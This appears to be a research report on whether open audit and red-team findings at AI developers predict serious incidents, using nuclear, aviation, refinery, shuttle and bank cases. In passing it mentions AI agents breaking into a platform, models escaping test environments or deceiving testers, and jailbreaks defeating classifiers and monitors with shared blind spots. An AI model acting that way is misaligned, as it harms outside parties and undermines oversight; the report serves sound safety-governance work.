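# Do Unremedied Audit and Red-Team Findings Predict Serious Incidents at AI Developers?

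## What counts as an unremedied finding, a precursor and an incident

Companies that develop advanced AI models look for faults in their own work. Their staff try to make the models produce harmful output, read security logs, audit procedures, and test whether a model deceives people or works around its instructions. They fix much of what they find, but some faults stay open for months and some come back after a fix. A board or regulator could act early on these faults if they reliably predicted serious incidents, but if they didn't, chasing every one would take safety staff away from more useful work.

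Nobody appears to have published a study that links an AI developer's unremedied findings to its later incidents. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from nuclear power, aviation and chemical plants, from accident investigations, from statistical work on inspections, and from a few incidents at AI developers. People in these fields use words like "finding", "precursor" and "near miss" loosely, but the argument depends on distinguishing them.

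### The terms

A *finding* is a fault or weakness that an audit, a red team (a group that attacks a system to expose its weaknesses), a monitor, a self-assessment or an employee has recorded. *Remediation* means removing the underlying cause. A finding is *unremedied* until somebody has done that, even if its ticket is marked closed. A *repeat finding* is one that turns up again after somebody recorded it or declared it closed.

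A *serious incident* involves actual harm to people, outside parties or critical systems, or actual loss of containment, meaning that a model escapes the environment its developer meant to keep it in. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, counts as a serious incident, but a red-team report that a model could write working attack code does not.

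Near misses and precursors fall between findings and incidents. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes near misses, or near accidents, as events that cause no damage or injury but could have done so under slightly different circumstances. A *precursor* is an event or condition on a path to an accident that leaves fewer barriers in the way, and a *barrier* is a control that must fail before a hazard becomes an accident. In one of her cases, analysts at a confidential reporting scheme for American pilots noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent wake of Boeing 757s, even when following at the required distance. Each of these events was a near miss, and the precursor was a spacing rule that did not keep aircraft clear of the wake. The analysts had a finding, but it did not reach the right officials at the Federal Aviation Administration, and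 nobody took corrective action until after several accidents.

Many findings are not precursors. An out-of-date policy document, for example, may have no way of leading to harm. Many precursors also go unnoticed, so they never become findings. Even after an accident, as Tamuz points out, investigators can struggle to tell whether an earlier condition was a precursor or a coincidence.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) outlines the barriers against one hazard, outsiders using a model for a catastrophic cyberattack. The barriers it lists are tests that should identify the capability before release, classifiers that block harmful output, monitoring after release, incident response, and the decision whether to deploy at all. If a red team finds a jailbreak, an input that gets a model past its safeguards, the importance of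 that finding depends on which barriers still work. The jailbreak may defeat the classifiers but leave the monitoring intact.

### Who produces findings, and what they report

Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, distinguishes the loose sense of "internal audit", any audit a company does on itself, from the technical sense, a team that is independent of senior management, reports to the board of directors, and judges whether the company's risk management works. Public information suggested that the leading developers did not have such a team when he wrote. At least one has since started to build one. OpenAI's undated job advertisement for a *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader* describes an audit team that is building the function "from the ground up".

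Internal auditors report on procedures and controls. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), which guide the profession worldwide, define a finding as a determination that there is a gap between the evaluation criteria and the condition of the activity under review. The criteria might come from a law, a company policy or the expected design of a control.

A red team's record looks different from an auditor's. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform that automatically turns each attack into findings. Each finding includes a severity from "Info" to "Critical", a score from 0 to 1 for how completely the model complied, the best attacking prompt and the model's response, the attack method, tags that map it to security frameworks, and a link to the full conversation. The findings have no fields for an owner, a deadline or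 a root cause. The severity combines the score with the category of the attacker's goal, so it measures how bad the output was but not how likely an outsider is to produce it. An auditor's rating covers both likelihood and impact, so adding "high" findings from the two sources gives a total without a clear meaning.

Security staff work from records of live use, which show who gained access to the system, what they asked it, and which events set off an alarm. These logs can contain true near misses, such as an attack that the company detected and blocked. Alignment evaluators test whether a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving its testers. Schuett sees a conflict of interest here because the people who run evaluations are often the people who build the model, and they may unintentionally play down a worrying result.

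Employees are the least regular source of findings and perhaps the easiest for companies to lose. Schuett imagines an engineer who believes that a model shows early signs of seeking power, but whose research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. If the engineer stays quiet, there is no finding to study. Pressure can also distort what auditors write down. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Two-Way Mapping* (2024), a guide to the changes between two editions of the institute's standards, lists management pressure to suppress or change findings as a situation that may impair auditors' independence.

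### The life of one finding

In an illustrative audit finding from Gomez and colleagues, a company's incident logs do not keep enough of a conversation for investigators to work out what happened, because a routine deletion schedule purges the data first.

An auditor discovers this by comparing the logs with some criterion, such as a company rule that investigators must be able to reconstruct any serious misuse. The auditor then rates the problem. The Institute of Internal Auditors requires auditors to weigh likelihood and impact and, where possible, to identify the root cause with management. They also estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with existing controls in place. Auditors must record a significant risk as a finding but have discretion over lesser ones, so two companies with identical faults can end up with different numbers of findings.

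The log finding is rated "medium" because it does no direct harm but weakens the company's analysis of causes and makes a repeat more likely. The auditors recommend keeping data from flagged sessions for longer, perhaps 90 days. Management responds with a playbook, due in the first quarter and subject to legal review, and information security becomes the owner. The auditors' final report must name the individuals responsible and the planned completion date.

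Somebody then has to fix the problem, and somebody else has to check the fix. The auditors ask about progress, update a tracking system and carry out follow-up assessments, putting more effort into more significant findings. Here, an auditor could easily do a proper check by picking a flagged session from 80 days ago and seeing whether the whole conversation is still there.

The finding can go unremedied at nearly every step. Information security may ignore it. The legal review may run past the first quarter, making the item overdue. The auditors must then obtain an explanation, and the head of audit must judge whether senior management has, by delay or inaction, accepted a risk beyond the company's tolerance. Management may also accept the risk openly because it believes storing private conversations for 90 days creates a worse problem than it solves. That can be a good decision. Under the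 institute's guidance, the record should then show the reason, the date and the name of the person who accepted the risk. If the head of audit thinks the risk exceeds the company's stated tolerance and senior management does not resolve the matter, it goes to the board.

The remaining failures are harder to see. An engineer might recover the one purged log from a backup but leave the deletion schedule unchanged, which fixes only the symptom. Or the owner might report that the new playbook is out, and the ticket closes without anyone noticing that the retention setting never changed. Such failures can go undetected because the standards let auditors choose which completed actions to follow up.

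Developers may be especially tempted to patch symptoms after red-teaming, because they can block the exact prompt in the report while close variants still work. Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors verify whether fixes address root causes "rather than specific prompts". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls for teams to track findings, rank them by risk, mitigate them, and verify that the fixes cause no new problems. It argues that without these steps red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". This practice does not seem well established. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), which compares AI red teams with those in cybersecurity, AI red teams often have no explicit accountability mechanisms, and they and their host organisations are less committed to coordinating with each other than their cybersecurity counterparts are.

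The number of open or overdue tickets is an inaccurate measure of unremedied findings for testing whether they predict incidents. It includes risks that somebody examined and sensibly accepted, and it leaves out findings where somebody patched only the symptom or closed the ticket without checking the fix, because the tracker shows these as done.

### Cause, common cause and forecast

If good data showed that developers with many unremedied findings have serious incidents more often, the pattern could have three different explanations, each calling for a different response.

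One claim is that open findings cause incidents. The 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax comes close to a pure case. As Gomez and colleagues recount, the company had risk registers and incident policies on paper but left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers then exploited them. To show causation, an investigator has to trace the steps from the fault to the incident and make a credible case that a fix would have interrupted them. Across many findings, the best evidence would come from an experiment or something close to one. For example, a company with more findings than its engineers could fix at once might choose by lottery which to fix first. If the fixed systems then had fewer incidents than comparable systems still in the queue, that would be strong evidence.

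Another possibility is that unremedied findings and incidents share a cause. Hurried or careless management at an AI developer could produce both a backlog of audit items and an escaped agent, even if the backlog did not contribute to the escape. If so, incidents should correlate even with findings unrelated to them. For example, developers with overdue paperwork on data retention would also have more break-ins through unrelated systems. The correlation should also shrink when researchers compare only developers with similar management, staffing and pace of release. In that case, fixing the findings would do little to prevent incidents unless the management changed too.

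The forecasting claim is more modest. It requires only that findings recorded before an incident separate dangerous cases from harmless ones better than chance, and that the rule for separating them also works on cases not used to design it. The claim doesn't depend on why the rule works, but the dates matter because someone who writes a rule after an incident can make it fit almost anything.

A forecast can hold without causation, as with the restaurant. Some causes are also of little use for forecasting. If every model on the market has some jailbreak, jailbreaks may help cause a great deal of misuse, but knowing that a particular model has one barely helps predict whether its developer will have an incident next year. Forecasts that rest on a common cause are fragile. Once managers know that the board watches the number of overdue items, they can close items quickly and badly, and the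 number stops reflecting how well they manage.

Raw counts can also mislead, because more findings may only mean more searching. Tamuz points out that because reporting to the pilots' scheme was voluntary, a change in the number of reports was not a reliable sign that flying had become more or less safe.

### How good is a warning?

An invented example shows how to measure a forecast. An AI developer records 1,000 findings in a year, and 5 of them lead to serious incidents. A rule meant to flag dangerous findings flags 4 of those 5, along with 10% of the other 995, or about 100.

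| | Incident follows | No incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | about 100 | about 104 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 895 | about 896 |
| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all findings that are followed by an incident, here 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%. (A base rate can also be calculated per developer, and the two are easy to mix up.) *Sensitivity* is the share of incidents preceded by a flagged finding, 4 out of 5, or 80%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged findings that are followed by an incident, 4 out of 104, or about 4%. *Relative risk* compares that share with the share for unflagged findings, 1 out of 896. A flagged finding is about 34 times as likely as an unflagged one to be followed by an incident.

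So the same rule catches 80% of the incidents and is wrong about 96% of the time when it raises an alarm. Both figures are correct. The low one follows from the base rate, as the general formula shows:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

With a base rate of 0.5%, false alarms far outnumber correct flags unless the false-alarm rate is very low. If the rule flagged only 1% of the harmless findings instead of 10%, the positive predictive value would rise to about 29%. Whether 4% is good enough depends on how much work or delay each flag causes. A hundred extra investigations a year might be worthwhile if they prevent four serious incidents, but a hundred delayed releases would be harder to justify.

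The example favors the rule because all five incidents grew out of something on record. If five more had occurred with no prior finding, sensitivity would fall from 80% to 40%, and a study that started from the list of findings would not detect the drop. The result also rests on very few incidents, so one more miss among the original five would lower sensitivity to 60%.

The better a developer responds to its warnings, the more they look like false alarms, unless someone records what the fixes prevented. Suppose the engineers fix three of the four dangerous findings in time. Only two incidents then happen, one of them flagged, so the rule seems to have a sensitivity of 50% and a positive predictive value of about 1%.

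## How nuclear power, aviation and chemical plants identify precursors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) looks for dangerous faults in nuclear plants by calculating how close each event came to core damage, the overheating that can melt a reactor's fuel. Core damage is so rare in American plants that the NRC can't find these faults by waiting for them to cause it. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, after an expert review had urged it to make more use of operating records.

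### From a plant's report to a probability

Nuclear plant operators must report certain failures and shutdowns to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), staff at Idaho National Laboratory, an NRC contractor, read these reports and keep those that meet at least one of a list of criteria, such as the loss of outside power, the failure of a safety system, or an emergency shutdown with complications. Reviewers can also keep a report if, in their experience, the event could have led to core damage. This screening removes about 85% of reports.

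An NRC analyst then reviews each remaining event and quickly rules out some because the equipment was degraded but could still do its job, or was out of service for less time than the plant's rules allow. The analyst rules out others with a rough calculation that uses pessimistic assumptions.

The rest get a detailed analysis based on an event tree. The tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and forks at each system that should respond, with one branch for success and one for failure. Every path ends in either a safe reactor or core damage. The analyst calculates the probability of a path by multiplying the chance of the starting event by the chance of each success or failure along the way.

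The NRC has a computer model of these trees for each plant. The analyst changes the model to match what happened, so a broken pump gets a failure probability of 1 while unaffected systems keep their usual probabilities. The analyst also considers whether the crew could have repaired the equipment or restored cooling some other way. The model then calculates the chance of core damage given everything that had already failed.

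If the reactor shut down unexpectedly or lost power, the event's score is the chance of core damage. If equipment was broken but was not needed during that time, the score is the increase in the chance of core damage over the period it was out of action. The NRC calls an event a precursor if its score is at least 1 in a million, although the threshold is higher for some shutdowns. An important precursor scores at least 1 in 10,000 and a significant one at least 1 in 1,000. A second analyst and a branch chief check every analysis. The plant's operator has 30 days to comment on a precursor, but the NRC makes the decision.

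In 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), operators filed 165 reports, and the first screening removed 141. The NRC identified nine precursors from the remaining 24 reports and a tenth from an inspection finding on a fault that no operator had described in such a report. Over the ten years to 2024, it identified 74 precursors. Two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so a count that treated all 74 alike would be a poor measure of how dangerous those years were.

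The annual report also comes close to providing evidence on unremedied findings. The NRC reviewed the precursors that involved inspection findings and named inadequate procedures and ineffective corrective action programmes as the most likely causes. A corrective action programme is a plant's system for recording faults and getting them fixed, so weak follow-up probably contributed to some of these precursors. However, the NRC worked backwards from the precursors, and the report doesn't give the number of plants that had equally weak programmes but no precursor, which a forecaster would need to know.

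The scores are also hard to check. NRC (2004) counted 18 events since 1979 that rated as significant. The worst was Three Mile Island, which did damage its core, and the next worst scored about a 1 in 100 chance of core damage. Even if the other 17 had all scored that high and every score had been correct, the chance that none of them would damage a core was above 80%. The lack of further accidents therefore fits the scores, but it would also fit scores several times lower.

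### Davis-Besse, 2002

In February 2002, staff at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio inspected the nozzles that carry control rods through the lid, or head, of the reactor vessel and found three leaking. One came loose during repairs, and investigators found that corrosion had made a cavity in the steel around it. Only a stainless steel lining was left to contain the reactor's high-pressure coolant over an area of about 16.5 square inches. The company concluded that the nozzle had probably leaked for six to eight years.

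Two more faults were discovered that autumn. After a large leak, emergency pumps have to draw spilled water from a sump in the reactor building and send it back through the core. Debris and unsuitable paint could have blocked the sump's intake screen, and debris that got through could have wrecked the high-pressure pumps. Both faults had existed since the plant was built.

The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) put all three faults into the plant's event trees for the year before discovery. The most dangerous path began with a large break in the corroded head, with a chance of about 0.026 over the year. Emergency systems would then have refilled the reactor as designed, but the plant would have needed the sump to keep it cool. The analysts put the chance of a blocked sump at 0.2, and the chance of failing to recover from the blockage at 0.8:

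0.026 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.0042

A small extra chance that operators would fail to start the recirculation brings this path to 0.0044. The other leading paths start from smaller breaks.

| Size of break | Chance of break in the year | What else goes wrong | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.026 | Recirculation from the sump fails | 0.0044 |
| Medium | 0.015 | Crew fails to cool the reactor quickly, and the high-pressure pumps fail | 0.0009 |
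| Medium | 0.015 | Crew cools the reactor, but recirculation from the sump fails | 0.0003 |
| Small | 0.17 | Crew fails to cool the reactor, and the high-pressure pumps fail | 0.0002 |
| Small | 0.17 | Crew cools the reactor, but heat removal and recirculation fail | 0.0002 |

Minor paths raise the total to 0.0062. Subtracting the plant's ordinary annual risk, about 0.00006, leaves the official figure of 6 × 10⁻³ (six chances in 1,000), which makes Davis-Besse a significant precursor.

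NRC inspectors had rated the same faults one at a time, on a scale that runs from green through white and yellow to red. They rated the head red, the sump yellow and the pumps white. The separate best estimates were about 0.0006 for the head, 0.000001 for the sump and 0.000003 for the pumps. The estimate for all three together was 0.006, roughly ten times their sum. A blocked sump hardly matters when large breaks almost never happen, but the corroded head made a large break thousands of times more likely.

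Because of this effect, analysts look for "windowed" events, meaning faults that overlap in time. They search up to a year of the plant's other reports for equipment that was out of action during the same period. This search can miss the failure of one of several parallel units, which operators don't usually have to report, though inspection reports reveal some of these failures. An AI developer that rates a jailbreak and a monitoring gap on separate tickets may be making the inspectors' mistake, without any later analysis to correct it.

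The figure of six in 1,000 is uncertain. When the analysts varied their assumptions, the result ranged from about 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 100, and the biggest uncertainty was how the sump would behave. They were also working with hindsight. The standard model had put a large break at 5 in a million per year and a sump failure at 5 in 100,000, and it ranked the sump 70th among the plant's components by how much its failure would raise the risk. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* acknowledges that the agency had described this type of damage as unforeseen. Event trees were good for grading the hole once somebody had found it, but they could not have warned anyone to look for it.

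### Aviation: people decide, and software helps

Aviation's confidential reporting depends on judgement, whereas the NRC uses calculation. NASA manages the Aviation Safety Reporting System, the American scheme that received the Boeing 757 warnings, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it. According to Tamuz, people in airlines, airports and control towers may report any event they think affects safety, except accidents and deliberate violations. If pilots report a possible infraction, the FAA may still act against them but won't suspend their licences, which gives them a reason to take part. Some pilots send only a few lines, apparently just for this protection, while others describe dangers in which nobody had broken a rule.

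The analysts who read the reports are retired pilots and air traffic controllers. They pick out urgent hazards for immediate warnings and study other significant events in depth, including what could have happened. When a near accident worries them, they search the database for similar ones, and after a crash they search for near accidents under similar conditions. They therefore rely on experience to decide what counts as a precursor. They don't investigate reports independently and can't order changes.

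American Airlines, its pilots' union and the FAA set up a different kind of scheme inside the airline. The airline's safety analysts could investigate its operations, and the three partners could retrain pilots, rewrite confusing procedures and press for changes in regulation. But a single airline may see only one case of a rare problem and dismiss it as chance. Analysts at the national scheme can spot the pattern, but they remove airlines' names to protect reporters, so nobody can trace a fault to a particular airline. AI developers that pooled their near misses would face the same choice between spotting rare problems and tracing faults to a particular company.

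Many airlines also monitor flight data, using software to flag ordinary flights that crossed a preset limit, for instance by approaching the runway too fast. This catches events that pilots overlooked or did not want to report. The software misses dangers for which nobody has set a limit.

The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) compared reporting systems across industries and found drawbacks to both high and low thresholds for what counts as a precursor. A high or very precise threshold can exclude dangerous events that nobody anticipated, while a low one can overwhelm analysts with false alarms and convince staff that the system is useless. The report suggested that even strict systems might need a way to report severe surprises. It also warned that a precise definition of a precursor may be impossible for a technology that is new or lacks quantitative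 risk analyses, a description that fits AI fairly well.

### Chemical plants: four tiers

After the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the American Petroleum Institute developed Recommended Practice 754, which sorts process-safety indicators into four tiers. Tier 1 covers the most serious losses of containment, in which material escapes from the pipes and vessels that should hold it, and Tier 2 covers lesser ones. Tier 3 covers challenges to safety systems, such as pressure exceeding its safe limit or a relief valve having to open. Tier 4 measures how well a site runs its safety work, and a common indicator is the number or share of corrective actions that are overdue.

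The standard sets the criteria for Tiers 1 and 2, so companies can compare their counts. Sites have much more freedom to choose their Tier 3 and 4 indicators, which they use mainly for internal management. A task that is overdue at one refinery may therefore be on time at another where managers set easier deadlines.

Most near misses and precursors, in the sense used here, would fall in Tier 3. Tier 4 is the closest thing in these industries to a count of unremedied findings, but it can mix overdue repairs to relief valves with overdue training records. Fewer overdue actions at the bottom of the pyramid may mean fewer explosions at the top, but the tiers only sort events and can't establish that relationship.

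### Why the age of a finding matters

Managers can see from an overdue action that time has passed, but the NRC also includes time in its risk score. For Davis-Besse's cracked nozzles alone, excluding the cavity, it put the added risk at about 5 in 100,000 for a year of operation and 6 in a million for six weeks. It compared the six-week period to the decision to let the plant keep running. NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, says the company's inspection was overdue and confirmed concerns that NRC staff and senior managers had raised unsuccessfully.

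The regulator counts exposure from when equipment stops being able to work, which is often well before anyone notices. If an emergency generator fails its monthly test and engineers work out that it couldn't have run since the last successful test, the exposure is a month, even if mechanics fix the generator that afternoon. Eight of the ten precursors in 2024 involved equipment that was unable to work. Five of these outages lasted between 92 and 96 days, and the longest lasted about a year. By the same logic, a jailbreak that a red team finds in September in a model released in June has already had three months of exposure.

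A simple model shows how exposure adds up. Suppose that something challenges a weakness λ times a month on average, and that all the remaining barriers fail with probability p each time. Accidents then occur at an average rate of λp a month. If the challenges arrive at random and don't affect one another, the chance of getting through t months without an accident is exp(−λpt), so the chance of at least one accident is:

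1 − exp(−λpt)

With two challenges a month and p = 0.01, this is about 2% after one month and 21% after twelve. (As a check, a year brings about 24 challenges, and 1 − 0.99^24 is also about 21%.) The next table keeps two challenges a month and varies p.

| Chance that the barriers fail (p) | Open 1 month | Open 3 months | Open 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.01 | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21% |
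| 0.1 | 18% | 45% | 91% |

A weakness with p = 0.001 that stays open for a year carries slightly more risk than one with p = 0.01 that stays open for a month. So a company that fixes its most severe findings first and never gets to the rest can build up a lot of risk from findings that each looked minor.

The chance of an accident depends as much on how often a weakness is seriously challenged as on p, the chance that any one challenge causes an accident. A weakness in a model that only a few employees can use may face two serious challenges a month. If the model were released to the public, the weakness might face 10,000 a month. At that rate, the chance of an accident within a year would be about 70% even if p were only 1 in 100,000.

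In the model, a finding that has been open for a year is no more likely to cause an accident in the next month than it was in its first month. The chance is 2% in both cases. If anything, a year without an accident suggests that the weakness is less dangerous. Suppose p could be 0.01 or 0.1, and both seem equally likely at the start. After a year of steady challenges without an accident, the probability that p is 0.1 falls to about 10%, because a weakness that bad would probably have caused an accident by then. Old findings that haven't caused an accident therefore include a larger share of harmless ones than new findings do. A researcher who compared accident rates per month might find that old findings look safer than new ones, even though leaving them open had caused accidents.

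Years without an accident are false reassurance when a safety barrier is weakening. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, a nozzle probably leaked for six to eight years without an accident while the metal around it thinned, so each accident-free year was weaker evidence that the next would be safe.

### Where the model breaks down for AI

The first difficulty for AI systems is estimating p. The NRC can estimate it because engineers broadly agree on which systems must respond to a broken pipe, and because they have long records of how often pumps and valves fail. AI developers have no agreed event trees. Gomez and colleagues' list of barriers against a catastrophic cyberattack could serve as the headings of one, but it has no probabilities, and a different hazard, such as an agent escaping from a test environment, would need a different tree. A developer can still use such a list to judge a finding,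 but a score of 6 in 1,000 would mostly reflect the developer's own guesses.

An AI developer can attack its own safeguards as often as it likes, whereas nobody can break a reactor vessel's head hundreds of times to see how often the sump blocks. If 300 independent and realistic attacks all fail, the true success rate is probably below 1%, but it is hard to make the attacks realistic.

Such a measurement also goes out of date. A reactor corrodes over years, while a developer can replace a model overnight and leave the finding open on the same ticket. The new version may lack the weakness or be much better at exploiting it. If p is 0.01 for six months and a more capable version then raises it to 0.03, the chance of an accident over the year, with two challenges a month, rises from 21% to about 38%. Nuclear engineers can date a fault back to the last successful test because the generator is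 still the same machine. A successful test of the previous version of a model is much weaker evidence about the new one, and a developer that reran its tests only on a calendar schedule could miss the change.

The formula also assumes that each challenge is independent of earlier ones. That is reasonable for storms that cut a plant's power, but an agent may keep notes on what failed and try something else, and human attackers certainly do. Suppose, hypothetically, that p starts at 0.01 and each failed attempt makes the next one 10% more likely to succeed. The chance that at least one of 24 attempts succeeds is then about 60%, compared with about 21% if p stays at 0.01. Attempts may also come in bursts. Thousands of people can copy a working jailbreak within days of its publication, and a monthly average hides that surge.

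Shared weaknesses between barriers may matter even more. If a classifier and a monitor each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are unrelated, both miss 1% of attacks. Suppose instead that the developer built both from the same model, and each misses half of the attacks that the other misses. Both then miss 5% of attacks. Still assuming two challenges a month, the chance of an accident within a year rises from 21% to about 70%.

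Nuclear plants also have shared weaknesses. At Davis-Besse, both emergency cooling systems and the containment spray drew on the same sump, so a blockage there would have disabled all of them. The NRC's models, however, include many of these links. In the Davis-Besse model, a single cooling fan fails with probability 0.002, so if failures were independent, two fans would fail together about 4 times in a million. The analysts used a probability of 160 in a million for the fans failing together from a common cause.

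The National Academy of Engineering committee pointed to a way to find links between failures that a risk model has missed. If two failures occur together more often than their separate rates would predict, they are probably not independent. An AI developer could check its own red-team records for this by counting how often attacks that got past the classifier also got past the monitor. If each misses 10% of attacks and the failures are independent, about 1% of attacks should get past both. A rate of 5% would indicate a shared weakness that neither system's own error rate shows.

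## What accident investigations found about earlier warnings

Accident investigators often discover that somebody had recorded one of the faults behind a disaster years before it happened. Official inquiries found this after a nuclear accident, a refinery explosion, the loss of a space shuttle and the collapse of a bank. These inquiries worked backwards from a disaster, unlike the NRC's analysts, who start with a fault and calculate how likely it was to end in disaster.

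### Three Mile Island, 1979

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, the plant where workers found the corroded reactor head in 2002. Coolant escaped through the valve, which sat on the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the reactor's coolant under pressure. Pressure fell, but the water level in the pressurizer rose. The operators apparently took the rising level to mean that the reactor had enough water, and they wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps that were refilling it. They were lucky, because the reactor was running at only 9% power and they closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

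The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* treated the 1977 event as a foreshadowing of the accident. The NRC and Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, both investigated the event at the time. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in an internal memo that at full power the same event could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. In January 1978, an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, another power company, also analysed the problem, and his analysis reached Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and its advisory committee on reactor safety.

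According to the Kemeny Commission, nobody followed up the finding by telling the companies running similar reactors what their operators should do. The finding had been open for 18 months when a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island on March 28, 1979. A control room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Coolant escaped for more than two hours. Worried by the high water level, the operators cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, which left much of the core uncovered.

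The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve open, if the operators had left the pumps alone. It said that Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had disregarded the earlier warnings. It also doubted that technical fixes would be enough without changes in organisations, procedures and attitudes.

### Texas City, 2005

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower while restarting a unit. Flammable liquid flowed out of a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded. The blast killed 15 people and injured 180.

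The earlier findings concerned both the equipment and the whole site. The stack belonged to a blowdown drum, which collects what the relief valves let out. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) lists attempts to remove such drums in 1991, 1993 and twice in 2002, along with a 1992 citation from the federal workplace-safety agency. Towers had also overfilled before. As for the site, a 2002 study warned of an impending major incident, a 2003 audit described the condition of infrastructure and assets as "poor", a 2004 review of audits found "systemic underlying issues", and the key risks for 2005 included "Texas City kills someone".

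People at the refinery knew about these problems, but it is less clear how far up the company that knowledge went. Claims Journal (2007) quotes Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the safety board, saying that executives and BP's board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" audits and risk information. She also said that BP had shared reports with executives in London, so at least some of the warnings reached them.

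BP often assessed risks at its refineries, but it focused more on personal safety (preventing accidents such as falls) than on process safety (preventing leaks and explosions). The safety board found that a lack of investment had undermined the follow-up to the 2002 study. The explosion happened about three years after that study's warning and about 14 years after the first listed attempt to remove the drums.

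The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) blamed the accident on organisational and safety deficiencies at all levels of BP. Dittrick (2007) reported in *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* that the board said many of the problems behind the accident were recurring ones that BP's own audits and investigations had already identified. BP said it disagreed with parts of the board's report.

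### Columbia, 2003

The space shuttle launched with a large external tank covered in insulating foam. NASA's design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris in flight, because even a light blow could damage the heat shield. On the shuttle's first flight, in 1981, debris damaged the heat shield enough that NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles.

Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam near one of the struts that joined the tank to the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) identified six cases of foam loss there before Columbia's last flight.

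| Launch | Foam missing from the ramp area | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Repaired the shuttle's heat shield and closed the report |
| January 1990 | Part of a hole 28 inches across | Poked vent holes in nearby foam to release trapped gas |
| June 1992 | About 26 by 10 inches | One office accepted the risk, and another ruled that there was no safety issue |
| October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | Nothing, because nobody noticed |
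| March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | Nothing, because nobody noticed |
| October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Asked for the cause and a fix, but kept flying |

Shuttle managers and engineers therefore knew of four losses. NASA had formally classed the first three as anomalies, so it had to resolve each problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. In October 2002, a group that reviewed launch photographs recommended classing the latest loss as an anomaly too. Managers refused and gave the team responsible for the tank until December 5 to report on the cause, although the next shuttle was due to launch on November 10. They later postponed the deadline until after the flight after that one, which was Columbia's.

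Columbia launched on January 16, 2003. Foam from the same ramp struck its left wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. The foam problem had gone unresolved for nearly 20 years. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's management practices "were as much a cause of the accident as the foam".

### Silicon Valley Bank, 2023

Silicon Valley Bank's deposits grew rapidly, and it put much of the new money into long-term securities. These lost value when interest rates rose, so the bank would take heavy losses if it had to sell them to repay depositors. It failed on March 10, 2023.

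The bank had 31 open findings from its supervisors at the time. The Federal Reserve published the full list, so readers can compare the findings with how the bank collapsed. Six were about liquidity, the bank's ability to pay out cash when customers ask for it. One was about its models of interest-rate risk, and three were about its board, its internal auditors and its risk-management programme. Another 13 were about computer systems, data or information security, which had little to do with the collapse.

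The bank's managers and directors had been told about these problems, and Federal Reserve staff knew too. In November 2021, staff considered rating the bank's governance as deficient. They decided they didn't have enough support for a downgrade, partly because another team had rated the bank satisfactory only months before. The downgrade came in August 2022. Staff then began to draft an informal enforcement agreement, which was still a draft when the bank failed. In December 2022, a memo to senior officials identified liquidity as the bank's greatest exposure in a recession. By then, clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year.

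The liquidity findings had been open for 16 months and the interest-rate finding for less than four. The overall ratings barely reflected the danger. Supervisors had rated the bank's liquidity "Strong" every year from 2017 to 2021 and lowered it only to "Satisfactory" in August 2022.

In the cover letter to its review, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed mismanagement by the bank's leaders, a board that failed to hold them to account, and its own supervisors, who "failed to take forceful enough action". A critic whose testimony the House Oversight Committee (2023) published put more weight on misdirected attention, arguing that examiners should have concentrated on the core financial risks. Only seven of the 31 findings directly concerned liquidity or interest rates, which gives that argument some support.

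### Why the warnings did not lead to a fix

At Three Mile Island, the warning never reached the people who needed it. The obvious remedy would have been to give operators better instructions, but at both the utility and Babcock & Wilcox, the people who best understood the plant had little contact with those who ran the training. An AI developer could repeat this mistake if its red team reported a weakness to the researchers who train the model but not to the staff who monitor customers' use of it.

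In the other cases, better communication would not have been enough, because people with some power to act already had the information. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had told its directors about the bank's weaknesses, and NASA's managers had discussed foam at formal reviews before launches.

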